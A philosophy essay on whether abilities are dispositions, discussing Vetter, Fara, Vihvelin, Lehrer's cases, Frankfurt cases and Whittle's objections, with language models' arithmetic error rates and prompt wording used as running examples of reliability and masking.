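The model with scattered errors raises a further difficulty for the proportion account. Vetter describes an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however someone drops it. It is surely fragile. But on the standard theory of "would if" statements, "it would break if dropped in this way" is true only if the object breaks in all the closest situations where someone drops it that way. Since the object always has a 1% chance of surviving, it survives in some of these situations. The statement is therefore false for every way of dropping the object, and the proportion of true statements is zero.

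Likewise, it is not strictly true of any sum that this model would get it right, because there is always a 3% chance that it would not. If a C-case is a type of situation, such as "being asked for 4,768 + 7,546", the model therefore scores zero rather than 97%. To avoid this, Vetter treats each case as a complete possible course of events, including the outcome of any chance process. In each complete case the model either gives the right answer or does not, and it gives the right answer in about 97% of them.

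As a different remedy, Manley and Wasserman suggest counting the cases in which the thing would *probably* respond. Vetter objects that this requires two thresholds, one for the proportion of cases and another for the probability in each case. She accepts that the extra complexity might be worthwhile if it explained something her simpler version does not.

This version does seem to explain something about language models. Suppose we say that a model can do a sum if it gets that sum right at least 95% of the time. The model with scattered errors can then do all 1,000 sums, and the model with carrying errors can do 970. If we raise the standard to 99%, the model with scattered errors can do none of them, while the other can still do 970. A single proportion gave both models the same score, but two numbers distinguish a model that is slightly unreliable everywhere from one that is completely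 reliable except in one area. Vetter also objects that this version describes a disposition to have a high chance of breaking, not a disposition to break. That objection has less force here, since networks compute probabilities.

A tester can measure the difference by asking each sum ten times. If the attempts are independent, the model with scattered errors has a probability of 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, of getting a given sum right all ten times. It will therefore get about 740 of the 1,000 sums right every time, and almost certainly none wrong every time. The other model will get the same 970 right and the same 30 wrong every time.

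Taking the most common of ten answers would remove nearly all the scattered errors but none of the carrying errors. To avoid those, the user would need to know which sums to work out another way. If a model's software always picks the most probable token, a tester learns nothing more by repeating a prompt, because the model will normally give the same answer each time. The tester has to change the prompt instead.

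### Ten ways to ask

Suppose a model gets 97% of sums right when the prompt has the form "4768 + 7546 =", but only 50% in each of nine other wordings, such as "What is the total of 4768 and 7546?" Averaged over all ten wordings, it gets about 55% right. To apply the proportion account, we have to decide whether the cases differ only in their numbers or also in their wording. Deciding which wordings to count is harder than deciding which sums to count, because there is no complete list of ways to ask for a sum.

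In Fara's formula, the prompt's wording fits naturally as part of circumstances C. The model has the ability to add when the prompt is in symbols, but lacks it or has it only unreliably when the prompt is in words. Whittle makes a similar point with a jumper who cannot usually clear a five-foot bar but reliably clears it in one fortunate set of circumstances. The jumper has a local ability without the corresponding global one.

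It is less clear whether to describe the good wording as a weak spot or the nine bad wordings as masks. If the model has only memorized the answers to certain strings of symbols, its successes are like the concrete block breaking. If it can add but has trouble finding the two numbers in an English sentence, the sentence is like packing around a glass. The scores are the same either way. One could test this by asking the model to copy out the two numbers before adding them. If its success rate rose to 97% in all ten wordings, the description of the bad wordings as masks would be much more plausible.

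### Does a habitual excuse any failure?

The most serious objection to Fara's account is that it allows too many excuses. Yli-Vakkuri makes the objection precise by rewriting the rule for habituals in three steps:

1. Fara's rule is that every case in which the condition holds and the response does not follow is a permissible exception.
2. This is equivalent to saying that, in every case that is not a permissible exception, the response follows if the condition holds.
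3. When Fara adds the closest possible situations, the rule becomes: leaving aside the permissible exceptions, the thing *would* respond if the condition held.

But this is a "would if" statement with an "other things being equal" clause. C. B. Martin had already rejected that solution in the paper that introduced the electro-fink. He saw no way to say which things must be equal without referring to the disposition itself. If the clause excludes whatever stops a fragile glass from breaking, "other things being equal, it would break" comes close to "it would break unless it didn't", which is true even of a steel cup.

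Fara could instead treat habituals as basic, without analysing them. Yli-Vakkuri replies that the old counterexamples would then return. Suppose Mary is disposed to smoke when she gets home from work, but her roommates take away her cigarettes every evening before she can. Without a theory of permissible exceptions, it seems plainly false that she smokes when she gets home. Fara's analysis would then wrongly imply that she has no such disposition.

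This argument succeeds against Fara's analysis as a reduction, meaning an explanation of dispositions in terms that do not already involve them. It is weaker against the idea that ability claims work like habituals. People use habituals without a theory of permissible exceptions, and they do not allow every exception. For example, nobody would say that John walks to school if he drove four days out of five because he preferred driving.

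The danger is greater when someone has an interest in the claim. The developer of a model that got 30 sums right and 970 wrong could insist that it can add four-digit numbers and that the 970 failures are permissible exceptions. Fara's rule alone does not exclude this. The excuse is unacceptable because it doesn't explain the failures. A genuine mask has a cause that we can identify independently of the failure, and removing the cause restores the response. For example, the glass breaks if someone unpacks it and strikes it, and Mary smokes if her roommates let her keep her cigarettes.

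The developer of the model with carrying errors might claim that the software was cutting off answers after four digits. This would explain the 30 errors, since a sum in which every column carries always has a five-digit answer. But about 60% of sums of two four-digit numbers have five-digit answers, including easy ones such as 4,000 + 7,000, so far more than 30 answers should have been wrong. The tester could also raise the limit and run the 30 sums again. If the answers were still wrong, they would be counterexamples to the ability claim rather than exceptions to it.

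Chance slips have no such cause to remove. They count as exceptions if they are rare enough for the purpose and do not cluster in one type of problem. A 3% error rate, for example, may be acceptable for rough estimates but not for payroll.

Sungho Choi, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, offers a general limit on excuses. He defines fragility by what would happen under ordinary conditions, meaning conditions outside the object that are ordinary for people who have the concept of fragility. This limit would prevent a developer from excusing the carrying errors, because their cause is inside the network. It would also count against a model that adds only in response to an unusual wording, because ordinary users phrase sums in many ways. Similarly, Choi accepts that if protective packing were common enough to be part of ordinary conditions, the glass inside it would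 no longer be fragile.

### Rare successes

The examples so far have concerned a model that usually succeeds but sometimes fails. With a dangerous capability, such as writing a program that breaks into a computer network, the important cases may be the occasional successes of a model that usually fails. Suppose that a model produces a working program in 1% of attempts. The habitual "this model writes working break-in programs when asked" is false, and 99 failures in every 100 attempts cannot plausibly count as permissible exceptions. Yet someone who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one program that works. If failed attempts have only minor consequences and success is easy to recognize, the model is able to provide what this person wants.

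A 1% success rate at addition has no such value. Someone who wants the sum of 4,768 and 7,546 is no better off with 100 different answers unless she has another way to check them, and then she hardly needs the model. Vetter asks what a proportion should be suitable for, and this example suggests that it should suit the use someone wants to make of the claim. Uses differ in how much harm a failure does and how much a single success achieves.

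The proportion account handles rare successes better than the habitual account because it allows a very low threshold. In Vetter's discussion of fragility, a glass breaks in perhaps less than 1% of all the situations it could be in, which include those where it sits safely in a cupboard, but a sturdy object breaks in an even smaller proportion. Likewise, a 1% success rate could be evidence of a real capability if a system without the relevant skill would almost never succeed. The same rate at guessing a two-digit number would not be evidence of a capability, because random guessing succeeds about as often.

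Low success rates are also easy to miss. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 37% chance of failing all of 100 independent attempts, so a tester who stopped there could easily conclude that it lacked the capability. Weak spots are even harder to find. In most contexts we can rightly call Manley and Wasserman's block sturdy, and a builder can rely on it, but a saboteur who has discovered its weak corner can break it whenever she likes. Someone who discovered a prompt that reliably produces a working break-in program would have the same sort of advantage, even if every other prompt failed.

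## Lehrer's cases: agents who cannot try

Vihvelin and Fara both explain an ability by what the agent does when she tries. Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection to Moore's analysis concerns people who cannot try. One is a man with an aversion to red sweets, whom later writers call Larry. In a second example, which Vetter and Jaster take from Peter van Inwagen, Betty is in a coma and cannot raise her arm.

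Applied to Larry, the argument runs as follows:

1. If Larry tried to take a red sweet, he would take one.
2. Larry is unable to try to take one.
3. He can take one only by trying to.
4. So Larry is unable to take one.
5. On Moore's analysis, the first premise is enough to make him able to take one.
6. So the analysis is false.

*The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle 2023) presents the argument as needing only the claim that the first two premises are consistent. One possible person of whom both are true is enough to refute an "if and only if" claim. The third premise excludes cases in which Larry picks up a sweet absent-mindedly, and we can stipulate that this premise is true of him.

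In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) are not entirely convinced of the first premise. If Larry somehow tried to take a sweet while he still had his phobia, he might reach for the bowl and recoil, and Moore's analysis would then correctly imply that he is unable to take one. The objection therefore needs a Larry whose aversion prevents him from trying but would not make an attempt fail, or who would try only if he had lost the aversion. Such a person seems possible, and Mandelkern et al. are willing to grant the premise.

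### Two kinds of coma

In presenting Vihvelin's reply, Vetter and Jaster point out that Betty's case is underdescribed. Her coma may have disabled the pathway by which trying to raise her arm makes it go up, or it may have left that pathway intact and prevented only the trying. Moore's analysis gives the same result in both cases, since either way she would raise her arm if she tried.

If the pathway is disabled, Betty *finkishly lacks* the ability, meaning that she does not have it now but would gain it if the stimulus occurred, like Martin's dead wire. Vihvelin's formula handles this case well. It counts Betty as able to raise her arm only if she already has everything she would contribute besides the trying. That includes a working pathway as well as bones and muscles, and she has no working pathway now, so she is unable to raise her arm.

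The formula depends on the properties Betty has now, so it does not matter that she would have to recover before she tried. Vihvelin also requires the "would if" statement to be causal. If we say that Betty would raise her arm if she tried, because she would have to have recovered first, we are reasoning backwards from the attempt to its preconditions. This reasoning is no evidence that anything in her now would turn an attempt into a movement.

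If the pathway works, the formula gives the opposite result. Betty has all the properties that would get her from trying to raising her arm, so she counts as able to raise it. Larry's arm and hand also work perfectly, so he counts as able to take a red sweet. Lewis's requirement that the agent keep these properties makes no difference here, because neither agent would need to gain any by trying. His repair concerns what happens between the stimulus, which is trying, and the response, but the trouble in these cases comes before the stimulus.

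Fara's principle about the ball nailed to a wall would imply that neither Betty nor Larry is able to act, but Clarke pointed out a drawback of the principle with his example of salt.

### Able to raise it but unable to try

Vihvelin (2004) replies that Betty is able to raise her arm in one sense and unable in another, because the meaning of "able" depends on context. This is plausible. A neurologist who has found the pathway intact may tell Betty's family that she can still raise her arm, meaning that she is not paralysed. A nurse deciding whether to leave her a call button will say that she can't. Vetter and Jaster accept that Betty has the ability in a good sense, and object only that the theory doesn't account for the nurse's sense.

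The distinction between general and specific abilities doesn't supply that sense. In Vetter and Jaster's example, a person with a severe phobia of spiders lacks both the general ability to touch a spider and the specific ability to touch the one in front of her. Her case is unlike that of the pianist under anaesthetic, who keeps her general ability to play, as one might say Betty keeps a general ability to raise her arm.

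Vihvelin explains the nurse's sense by adding dispositions to the bundle. Betty has the disposition to raise her arm when she tries, but she lacks the ability to choose, on the basis of reasons, to raise it. That ability is also a bundle of dispositions.

This reply works fairly well for Larry. Suppose someone offers him a thousand dollars to take a red sweet. He wants the money and knows how to get it, but he still does not form the intention. The offer does not cure his phobia, so we can't dismiss his failure as an effect of finks. He lacks the disposition, which most people have, to choose a red sweet when there is a good enough reason to. The bundle has to include this specific disposition, since Larry may respond well to reasons on every other subject.

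In Betty's case, Vetter and Jaster argue that the reply "merely shifts the problem". The coma may affect the dispositions in the larger bundle just as it affected the original one, leaving each mechanism intact but preventing its stimulus from occurring. They replace raising an arm with adding 279 and 315 in one's head, where each step takes a person from one mental state to another. Suppose Betty's coma prevents her from having any mental states but leaves intact all the mechanisms that would take her from each one to the next. She would then have all the relevant dispositions, but there is a very good sense in which she could not do the sum.

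Vetter and Jaster conclude that abilities differ from dispositions in an important way. A disposition needs only a mechanism that would turn a certain input into a certain output, and the mechanism can exist even if it never receives the input. To be able to do something, at least in one important sense, the agent must also be able to start the process herself. (A language model trained never to attempt a task raises a similar question.)

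### Trying to try

The reply about Larry relied on a disposition to choose, so its strength depends on the account of choosing. Clarke and Reed complain in a footnote to *Free Will and Agential Powers* that Vihvelin's 2004 paper does not provide one. She analyses the dispositions that make up an ability to do what one might choose to do, but not those that make up the ability to choose. Fara acknowledges that his analysis covers only what people do as a result of trying, and offers no account of the ability to try.

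The gap is much older than new dispositionalism. John Locke held that a person is free with respect to an action if she has the power to do it or not do it, depending on which she wills. He recognized that this account could not sensibly explain freedom to will.

The "would if she tried" formula fails when applied to trying itself. It implies that Larry is able to try to take a red sweet if and only if he would try to take one if he tried to try. If trying to try is a further act, we need to know whether he is able to do that, and we have to apply the formula again, to trying to try to try. If trying to try is the same thing as trying, the formula is trivially satisfied, because anyone who tries tries. Larry would then be able to try to take a red sweet, which Lehrer denied.

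Vihvelin (2013) avoids the regress by denying that a narrow ability to do something requires a narrow ability to try to do it. She argues that a disposition to respond to a stimulus does not require a disposition to undergo that stimulus in response to something else. For example, a vase can be disposed to break when struck without being disposed to get itself struck. So if an ability is a disposition to act in response to trying, it does not require a disposition to try.

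Clarke doubts the general claim about dispositions, but his main point is that abilities may be special even if that claim is true. He imagines a medieval knight who is clever, agile and wide awake. The knight is not able to look around for an iPhone, because he has no idea what one is and so cannot want or intend to look for one. The absence of iPhones doesn't explain this inability, since it would affect only his chances of finding one. For this action, at least, having the ability seems to require the power to try.

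Clarke also shows that this requirement need not bring back the regress. Vihvelin defines trying as an intention or desire that gets an action started. People often acquire intentions without performing any act. Someone who arrives at her office in the morning, for example, comes to intend to open the door without deciding to. The power to try can therefore be a disposition to acquire certain intentions or desires. Such a disposition is often not an ability to act, and its stimulus need not be trying.

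This seems the right way to stop the regress, but a new dispositionalist still has to explain how a person's beliefs, desires and reasons lead to intentions, and why Larry's do not lead to an intention to take a red sweet. Decisions are harder to fit in than the intention at the office door, because deciding is something a person does.

### Available acts

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the "would if" statement but restrict the acts it covers. On their analysis, a person can do something if and only if there is some *practically available* act such that she would do that thing if she tried to do the act. The act she tries to do can differ from the thing she does. For example, a skilled golfer who misses because of a freak gust was able, in one sense, to make the shot, because he would have made it if he had tried to aim to the right of a certain tree.

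On their account, an act is typically available to a person if she could reasonably conclude in favour of doing it, given the goal of doing or not doing the thing in question. She must also know that the act is a way of achieving that goal. They illustrate this with Lizzie, who is on a plane that is rapidly losing height. One of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot, and the others ignite the fuel. Lizzie can press any button, including the right one, but she doesn't know which one it is. If she had told the crew that she could turn on the autopilot, they would rightly blame her.

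They allow for a second, objective reading, on which availability depends on all the relevant facts, not just those the agent knows. A bystander who knows which button is right could truly say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot and just has to press that button.

The analysis handles Larry's case by restricting which actions count as available. Someone with his phobia could not reasonably settle on taking a red sweet, so that action is not available to him. He is therefore unable to take one, even if he would take one if he tried. Mandelkern and colleagues admit that what a person is able to do may influence what it is reasonable for her to conclude. They accept this circularity because they aim to clarify what ability claims mean, not to reduce them to something else.

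Kittle replies with a variant in which Larry does not know he has a phobia. Larry looks at the bowl and reasonably concludes in favour of a red sweet, but his phobia still prevents him from trying to take one. The act now seems to be available to him, and he would succeed if he tried, so the analysis implies that he can take a red sweet. Kearl and Wallace give a very similar example in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, where a well-meaning therapist has misled a woman about her phobia. They point out that the objective reading avoids the problem, because the phobia is among the relevant facts whether or not she knows about it. But they think this reading assumes the ability to try without explaining it.

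Kittle finds the same weakness in an earlier proposal by Roderick Chisholm, who added to the "would if" statement the condition that nothing is already causally sufficient for the person not to try. Suppose Kasumi has a one in ten thousand chance of getting a phone call telling her that she has won a car in a draw she does not know she has entered. The call never comes. If she had tried to claim the prize, she would have got it, and nothing was causally sufficient for her not to try, since the call might have come. Yet claiming the prize was not in her power. Compatibilists also cannot use Chisholm's condition, because if determinism is true, something is causally sufficient for every failure to try.

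Kittle uses these cases to construct a dilemma for anyone who adds a condition to the "would if she tried" analysis. If the condition does not correctly identify who is able to try, people like Larry will remain counterexamples. If it does, it is already an account of being able to try. On the usual version of the analysis, trying is the action itself, under a description that leaves open whether it succeeds, and not a separate event before the action. An account of being able to try would therefore be an account of being able to act, and the "would if" statement would be redundant.

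The second half of the dilemma seems to need more argument. In an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, John can't fix the fridge but can try to. Something has to distinguish being able to try from being able to succeed, and the "would if" statement does so. Kittle could answer that a good account of being able to try would apply directly to fixing the fridge, but that remains to be shown. The argument also has less force against Vihvelin, who treats trying as an intention or desire, not as the action itself. Kittle concedes that an analysis based on choosing can survive Lehrer's objection if it excludes choosing from its scope and there is a separate account of the ability to choose. Vihvelin could respond similarly.

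Vihvelin adopted Lewis's analysis of dispositions, but Lewis himself took a new approach to abilities in notes published after his death. Kearl and Wallace report his proposal that a person is able to do something if and only if some basic action (one she can do without first doing anything else) would amount to doing it, and there is no obstacle to that basic action. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action even if things were slightly different. Larry's phobia plausibly qualifies, since it would still stop him if the bowl were a little closer or the sweets a little larger. The proposal would then classify Larry correctly. Kearl and Wallace object that it again leaves the ability to perform basic actions unexplained.

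### Phobias, comas and sleep

New dispositionalists have a good answer to Lehrer's objection when the agent lacks part of the basis for the act and would gain it only if she tried. They also have what they need to answer it in Larry's case, but Vihvelin's 2013 account does not use it consistently. According to Clarke, she holds that a narrow ability includes the psychological capacity to use one's skills, and that pathological fears can take it away. Yet she also holds that a person may have a narrow ability to do something she is unable to try to do, and under her formula Larry has the ability because his arm is sound. She could remove the conflict by making the disposition to choose for reasons part of every narrow ability, but then meeting the formula's condition about trying would no longer be sufficient for having the ability.

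The coma that leaves every mechanism intact is a harder case. A defender might add to the bundle a disposition to wake when disturbed. Betty lacks this disposition, because the mechanisms she retains lead from one mental state to another, and none leads from a shake of the shoulder to a waking thought. But someone who is merely asleep has that disposition and all the others, so on this account she can add 279 and 315 in her sleep. Vihvelin herself holds that a guitarist who is sound asleep lacks the narrow ability to play. If that is right, the sleeper has the whole bundle but not the ability, and new dispositionalists have yet to say what she is missing.

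## Objections to reducing abilities to dispositions

Lehrer's objection depends on people who cannot try. Vetter raises a different problem about trying, which is that people who are healthy and wide awake often exercise their abilities without it. Her first argument runs as follows:

1. If the ability to do something is the disposition to do it when one tries, then a person exercises the ability only when she does the thing because she tried to.
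2. People often exercise an ability to do something without trying to do it.
3. So the ability is not that disposition.

The first premise reflects how dispositions work in general. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the glass has not manifested its disposition to break when struck, although it may have manifested another one. For the second premise, Vetter reports scratching her nose while thinking about a sentence. She had neither decided nor intended to do it, but she still needed motor abilities to coordinate her arm and fingers. Similarly, a cyclist who nearly loses her balance on a wet road stays upright through a series of movements she has neither the time nor the need to choose. Fara's restriction to voluntary actions doesn't exclude either example, since anyone can try to scratch her nose.

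A new dispositionalist can reply that the analysis specifies when a person has an ability, not what the ability is. Someone who scratches her nose absent-mindedly would also scratch it if she tried, so the analysis correctly implies that she is able to scratch it. Lewis's analysis of dispositions likewise specifies only when something has a disposition. This is enough for the argument about determinism, because that argument concerns abilities that people have but are not exercising.

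Vetter grants that this reply may be enough for the debate about free will, but objects that it leaves us without an account of what abilities are, which other theories need. Virtue reliabilists, for instance, hold that knowledge is true belief that a person owes to her abilities, so they have to know what counts as exercising one. The reply therefore keeps the "if and only if" claim but gives up the simpler and more attractive claim that an ability just *is* a disposition to act when one tries.

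### Abilities that trying spoils

Vetter's second argument is against the "if and only if" claim itself, and uses cases of people who have an ability but would not succeed if they tried to exercise it. Some of her examples are true by definition, since nobody can play with her jewellery absent-mindedly by trying to. Others are facts about skill. A pianist may be able to make a certain movement only while playing a difficult piece. If asked for that movement alone, she doesn't know how to begin it and has to start the piece again. Some people move or sing gracefully until they try to, and then become stilted.

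Her most persuasive example is a brilliant poet who sits at her desk for days and writes nothing, until a poem comes to her while she is washing the dishes. It is not true that she would write a poem if she tried hard enough, but if she cannot write poems, probably nobody can. A theory that requires success in only a suitable proportion of cases can account for the golfer's missed putt, but it handles the poet less well because she fails nearly every time she tries.

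Vetter considers three replies, each drawing on an idea from the philosophy of action. Jennifer Hornsby and Brian O'Shaughnessy hold that every action is also an attempt to perform it. If so, Vetter did try to scratch her nose, and the first group of examples are no longer counterexamples. But this doesn't help with the poet, who tries for days without success, since nobody holds that every attempt succeeds.

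Fara suggests that trying can be indirect. He usually fails to fall asleep by willing himself to, but closing his eyes and doing long division in his head often works, and he counts this as trying to sleep. The poet might likewise try to write a poem by going for a walk. Vetter objects that almost anything helpful would then count as trying. A deaf man can have an operation that would let him hear, a non-swimmer can take lessons, and someone who wants to jump three metres into the air can find a trampoline, but none of them has the ability yet.

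This objection is less damaging if we combine Fara's idea of trying with Vihvelin's formula, which requires a person to already have everything that she herself would contribute. The deaf man and the non-swimmer don't meet this requirement. The person with the trampoline is a harder case, because her legs need no improvement, and Vihvelin would have to exclude trampolines from the test cases for jumping. Vetter also points out that the poet still has direct ways of trying, and that these fail. She adds that a bridge is not disposed to break under stress just because it would break if someone dropped a helicopter on it. She is right about the bridge, but a poet who has learned to leave her desk might succeed in a fair proportion of her attempts, if we count her walks as attempts.

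The third reply is that the stimulus for one act can be the intention to do another, suitably related act. The pianist intends to play the piece, and her finger movement is part of playing it. Vetter objects that a commuter can be able to take one particular step on the way to work without being disposed to take it when she intends to walk to work, because she could take any of thousands of slightly different steps instead. Her intention explains a step she actually took if it caused that step, but an ability claim requires a general connection between a kind of intention and a kind of act, which is missing here. The reply works better for the pianist, because the score leaves her much less choice about how to move.

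So trying is the wrong stimulus for some abilities, and for others it works only if we understand "trying" more broadly than usual. Vihvelin's 2013 book allows for this by applying the formula to only some narrow abilities. Vetter thinks this restriction creates a problem, because philosophers usually begin with an everyday ability, such as playing the piano, and apply their conclusions to the ability to choose for reasons or to act otherwise. If the analysis fits only some abilities, they need a separate reason to think it fits these last two. An opponent could accept everything new dispositionalists hold about pianists and still deny that it applies to free will.

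### Succeeding at what one does

A rival view defines abilities without reference to trying. Gilbert Ryle suggested that knowing how to do something is partly a tendency to do it well when one does it. The virtue reliabilists Ernest Sosa and John Greco describe abilities or competences as dispositions to succeed. As Vetter states the view, a person is able to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it successfully when she does it at all. On this view, an archer is competent because she would probably hit the target if she shot at it, and the poet is able because the poems she writes are good, however they come to her.

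Vetter finds that this view fails for some of the simplest abilities. Raising an arm succeeds when the arm goes up, and nobody can raise an arm without its going up. So "if he raised his arm, he would succeed" is true of everyone who has an arm, including a man whose arm is paralysed. If such trivial statements correspond to dispositions, the paralysed man is able to raise his arm, and if they don't, nobody is. Both results are absurd, and the same problem arises for bending a leg, moving one's eyes and doodling.

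A defender could reply that the problem comes from the verb. "Hit the target" also implies success, and we avoid the difficulty by asking what would happen if the archer *shot*. But Vetter sees no corresponding description for raising an arm. The obvious candidate is trying to raise it, and Sosa's later work does describe a disposition to succeed when one tries. That version classifies the paralysed man correctly but misclassifies the poet again.

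The success view therefore works best for things that people can do badly, such as adding two integers. Someone who adds 58 and 67 and forgets the carry gets 115. She has still done an addition, though wrongly, so it is not trivially true that she would get the right answer if she did the sum.

According to Vetter, the two theories have the same weakness. Each connects the act to something else, either an attempt that comes before it or a success that comes with it, and for some abilities the connection is missing or trivial. She admits that she has not ruled out every other theory of this form, and she mentions accounts without it, such as John Maier's, on which a person is able to do something if they have the option of doing it in enough possible situations. Another possibility is that "ability" has several overlapping meanings and each theory describes one of them. Vetter has no argument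 against this, but anyone who accepts it must check which meaning is relevant before using either theory.

### A swimmer tied to a chair

Whittle instead questions whether the abilities the theory describes are the ones that matter for responsibility. She distinguishes between global and local abilities, which differ in degree. Sally's global ability to sing covers a wide range of circumstances, while a fairly local ability holds a few of them fixed, such as the presence of her aunt. An "all-in" local ability holds everything relevant fixed, including the person's exact state.

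In one of her examples, Ben is an excellent swimmer, but someone has tied him to a chair, and he watches helplessly as a child drowns in a lake. The argument is short:

1. The dispositional analysis shows at most that people have global abilities to do things they do not do.
2. Ben has the global ability to swim, since he usually swims when he tries.
3. Ben is not responsible for failing to save the child.
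4. So a global ability to do something is not enough to make a person responsible for not doing it.

Randolph Clarke published a similar criticism in 2009. According to Vetter and Jaster, he and Whittle both argue that new dispositionalism is plausible at best for general abilities, while free will may require the more specific ability to act otherwise in one's actual situation. Opponents of compatibilism have never denied that people have global abilities if determinism is true. Whittle quotes Peter van Inwagen's remark that determinism is irrelevant to whether someone is a French-speaker, although it may be relevant to whether she can speak French on a particular occasion.

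Vihvelin has a good answer to this objection, because on her view free will requires wide abilities, not just narrow ones. Ben has the narrow ability to swim, but the ropes stop him from swimming, so he lacks the wide ability and nobody should blame him. The objection shows that a theory of free will needs more than a theory of narrow abilities, and Vihvelin accepts this.

### A device in Jones's brain

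The appeal to wide ability is less convincing in a case that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. In Whittle's version, a scientist, Black, implants a device in the brain of Jones, who intends to kill the Mayor. If Jones wavers, the device will force him to keep to his intention. Jones never wavers, and he kills the Mayor without the device doing anything. Frankfurt concluded that a person can be morally responsible for an action even if he could not have done otherwise.

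New dispositionalists agree that Jones is responsible but hold that he could have done otherwise. Fara treats the device as a mask, which would stop Jones from exercising his ability without removing it, as packing keeps a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. Vihvelin and Michael Smith consider only Jones's own properties, not the device.

Whittle asks why we should set the device aside when we do not set aside Ben's ropes. If the right question about Ben is what he can do while tied to the chair, the right question about Jones seems to be what he can do while the device is in his brain. In those circumstances he never succeeds in doing otherwise. Fara's phrase "in circumstances C" is too ambiguous to settle this. It can mean that Jones, who is now in these circumstances, has the ordinary ability to do otherwise, or that he has the ability to do-otherwise-with-the-device-present. Fara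 needs the first reading to conclude that Jones can do otherwise, but we need the second to excuse Ben.

One could reply that Ben has temporarily lost his global ability to swim, while Jones keeps his global ability to do otherwise. Whittle answers that nothing in Fara's analysis explains this difference. She also argues that responsibility does not require a global ability to do otherwise. In another of her examples, conditioning in a concentration camp has left a woman named Olive unable to disobey orders, except for rare instructions from a man named Derek, which she knows she can refuse. Derek tells her to smash some windows, and she does. Olive lacks the global ability because she would fail to do otherwise in most cases, but she seems responsible for the windows. If these judgments are right, a global ability is neither necessary for responsibility nor, as Ben's case shows, sufficient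 for it.

A better reply is that the ropes are actually restraining Ben, while the device has no effect on Jones. But Whittle points out that something inactive can still affect what a person or thing is able to do. A patient may be able to do less because their pacemaker is inactive. Whittle also imagines an oven that is ordinary except that its "on" switch triggers a self-destruct mechanism. Nobody ever switches the oven on, so the mechanism never does anything, but the oven is still not able to heat food.

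The oven example shows that a standby mechanism can make a difference before it acts. It does not match Jones's case exactly, because the self-destruct mechanism is an integral part of the oven, whereas Black's device came from outside Jones. The oven is more like Clarke's example of Sam, whose own loose nerves would disconnect if he tried to raise his arm. But it is not obvious that Black's device remains separate from Jones, and Whittle notes that inserting it might alter his frontal lobe. If Black had instead used a pill that floated undissolved in Jones's stomach, Jones himself would be unchanged. So a new dispositionalist who relies on intrinsic properties has to decide which things are parts of Jones and which are merely inside him.

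Vihvelin's account of wide ability distinguishes Ben from Jones without relying on whether anything is active. The ropes are an obstacle because they would make Ben's attempt fail. The device is not an obstacle by her definition, because it would act as soon as Jones wavered, before he could make an attempt, so he has the wide ability to spare the Mayor. But Franklin argues in his review of her book that she does not defend this distinction between preventing an attempt and making it fail. Whittle similarly objects that Jones is in no position to bring about the attempt on which his supposed ability depends. She compares him to a man in a coma who would get out of bed if he decided to. Vihvelin's account therefore gives the right answer about Ben, but the dispute about Jones becomes one about what counts as an obstacle. A compatibilist could also drop the claim that Jones could have done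 otherwise and agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require it, but that would mean giving up much of what new dispositionalists set out to defend.

### Masks and removers

The disagreement about Jones is partly about whether the device masks his ability or removes it. Fara's work on dispositions offers a test based on whether the interference is temporary or entrenched. He thinks a wooden barrel nailed to a restaurant floor is not disposed to roll, because being nailed down has become its normal condition. Whittle replies that the barrel, considered without the nails, still has a disposition to roll that other barrels share and bricks lack. She also doubts that duration is what matters. A week-long phobia of spiders makes a person unable to hold a spider during that week, and Black's device could stay in Jones's brain for the same length of time.

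Without a better test for whether something removes an ability or only masks it, opponents of compatibilism can say that far more things remove abilities. Whittle imagines Stella, who decides to steal after careful deliberation. Nobody has coerced her, she has no mental disorder, and she has often refrained from stealing on similar occasions. Suppose determinism is true and a property of her brain, together with her circumstances and the laws of nature, guarantees her decision. A new dispositionalist will want to say that this property masks her ability to refrain. An opponent can say that it removes the ability, just as a phobia would.

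The natural response is that Stella weighs reasons and a person with a phobia does not, at least about spiders. This seems the right place to draw the line between masks and removers, but it depends on an account of the ability to choose for reasons, which neither Fara's analysis nor Vihvelin's formula about trying supplies. "Mask" and "remover" are useful names for the two kinds of case, but without such an account we can't determine which kind a given case is.

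### Which circumstances belong to an ability

In *Abilities to do otherwise*, Kittle uses an example from Elizabeth Prior to show that circumstances are part of what defines a disposition. At ordinary temperature and pressure, salt dissolves in water and nail polish does not, but at a very high temperature and pressure, both dissolve. So "disposed to dissolve in water" does not distinguish salt from nail polish unless we assume certain circumstances.

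The same is true of abilities. Ann wants to take her frail father, Julian, out for coffee, and she asks her brother whether Julian can walk, meaning whether he can manage fifty metres of flat driveway. Her brother, whose own drive is very steep, may want to know whether Julian can walk down a slope. Julian may have one of these abilities and lack the other. Both are still intrinsic, because each depends on the state of his legs and not on where he is. He can walk short distances on flat ground even while sitting in an armchair.

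Kittle objects to the seemingly simpler approach of choosing one privileged set of circumstances for each kind of act. A person who can jump 1.2 metres on Earth can jump several times as high on the Moon. If the ability to jump is tied to the Earth's gravity, an astronaut on the Moon would be able to jump six metres without having the ability to do so.

Kittle's example of Marty bears on Clarke's worry that one has to know what an ability is to tell what would mask it. Marty can memorize the order of a shuffled pack of cards unless there is too much noise. If he is entering a memory competition, where the room will be quiet, noise is a mask, and failing in a noisy room is no evidence that he lacks the ability he needs. If he hopes to win money in a casino, he has to cope with noise, so the same failure shows that he does lack the ability he needs. Marty's plans determine which ability is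 worth asking about, but not whether he has it.

Vihvelin could answer that such circumstances belong to the opportunity, and so to the wide ability. Kittle anticipates this and replies that the circumstances in the definition of an ability are hypothetical, whereas an opportunity consists of a person's actual circumstances. In his example, Rachel can run on most surfaces, but an old knee injury flares up on slopes of five per cent, and she is standing at the foot of one. Vihvelin can say that Rachel has the narrow ability to run and that the slope is an obstacle, which correctly implies that she cannot run up it. But the slope is no obstacle to most runners, and Rachel differs from them because of her knee. An account that mentions only one narrow ability to run, which she and they all have, wrongly attributes the difference to the slope. It is better to say that they have a second narrow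 ability, to run up slopes of this kind, which she lacks. Vihvelin could accept this and still hold that abilities are dispositions.

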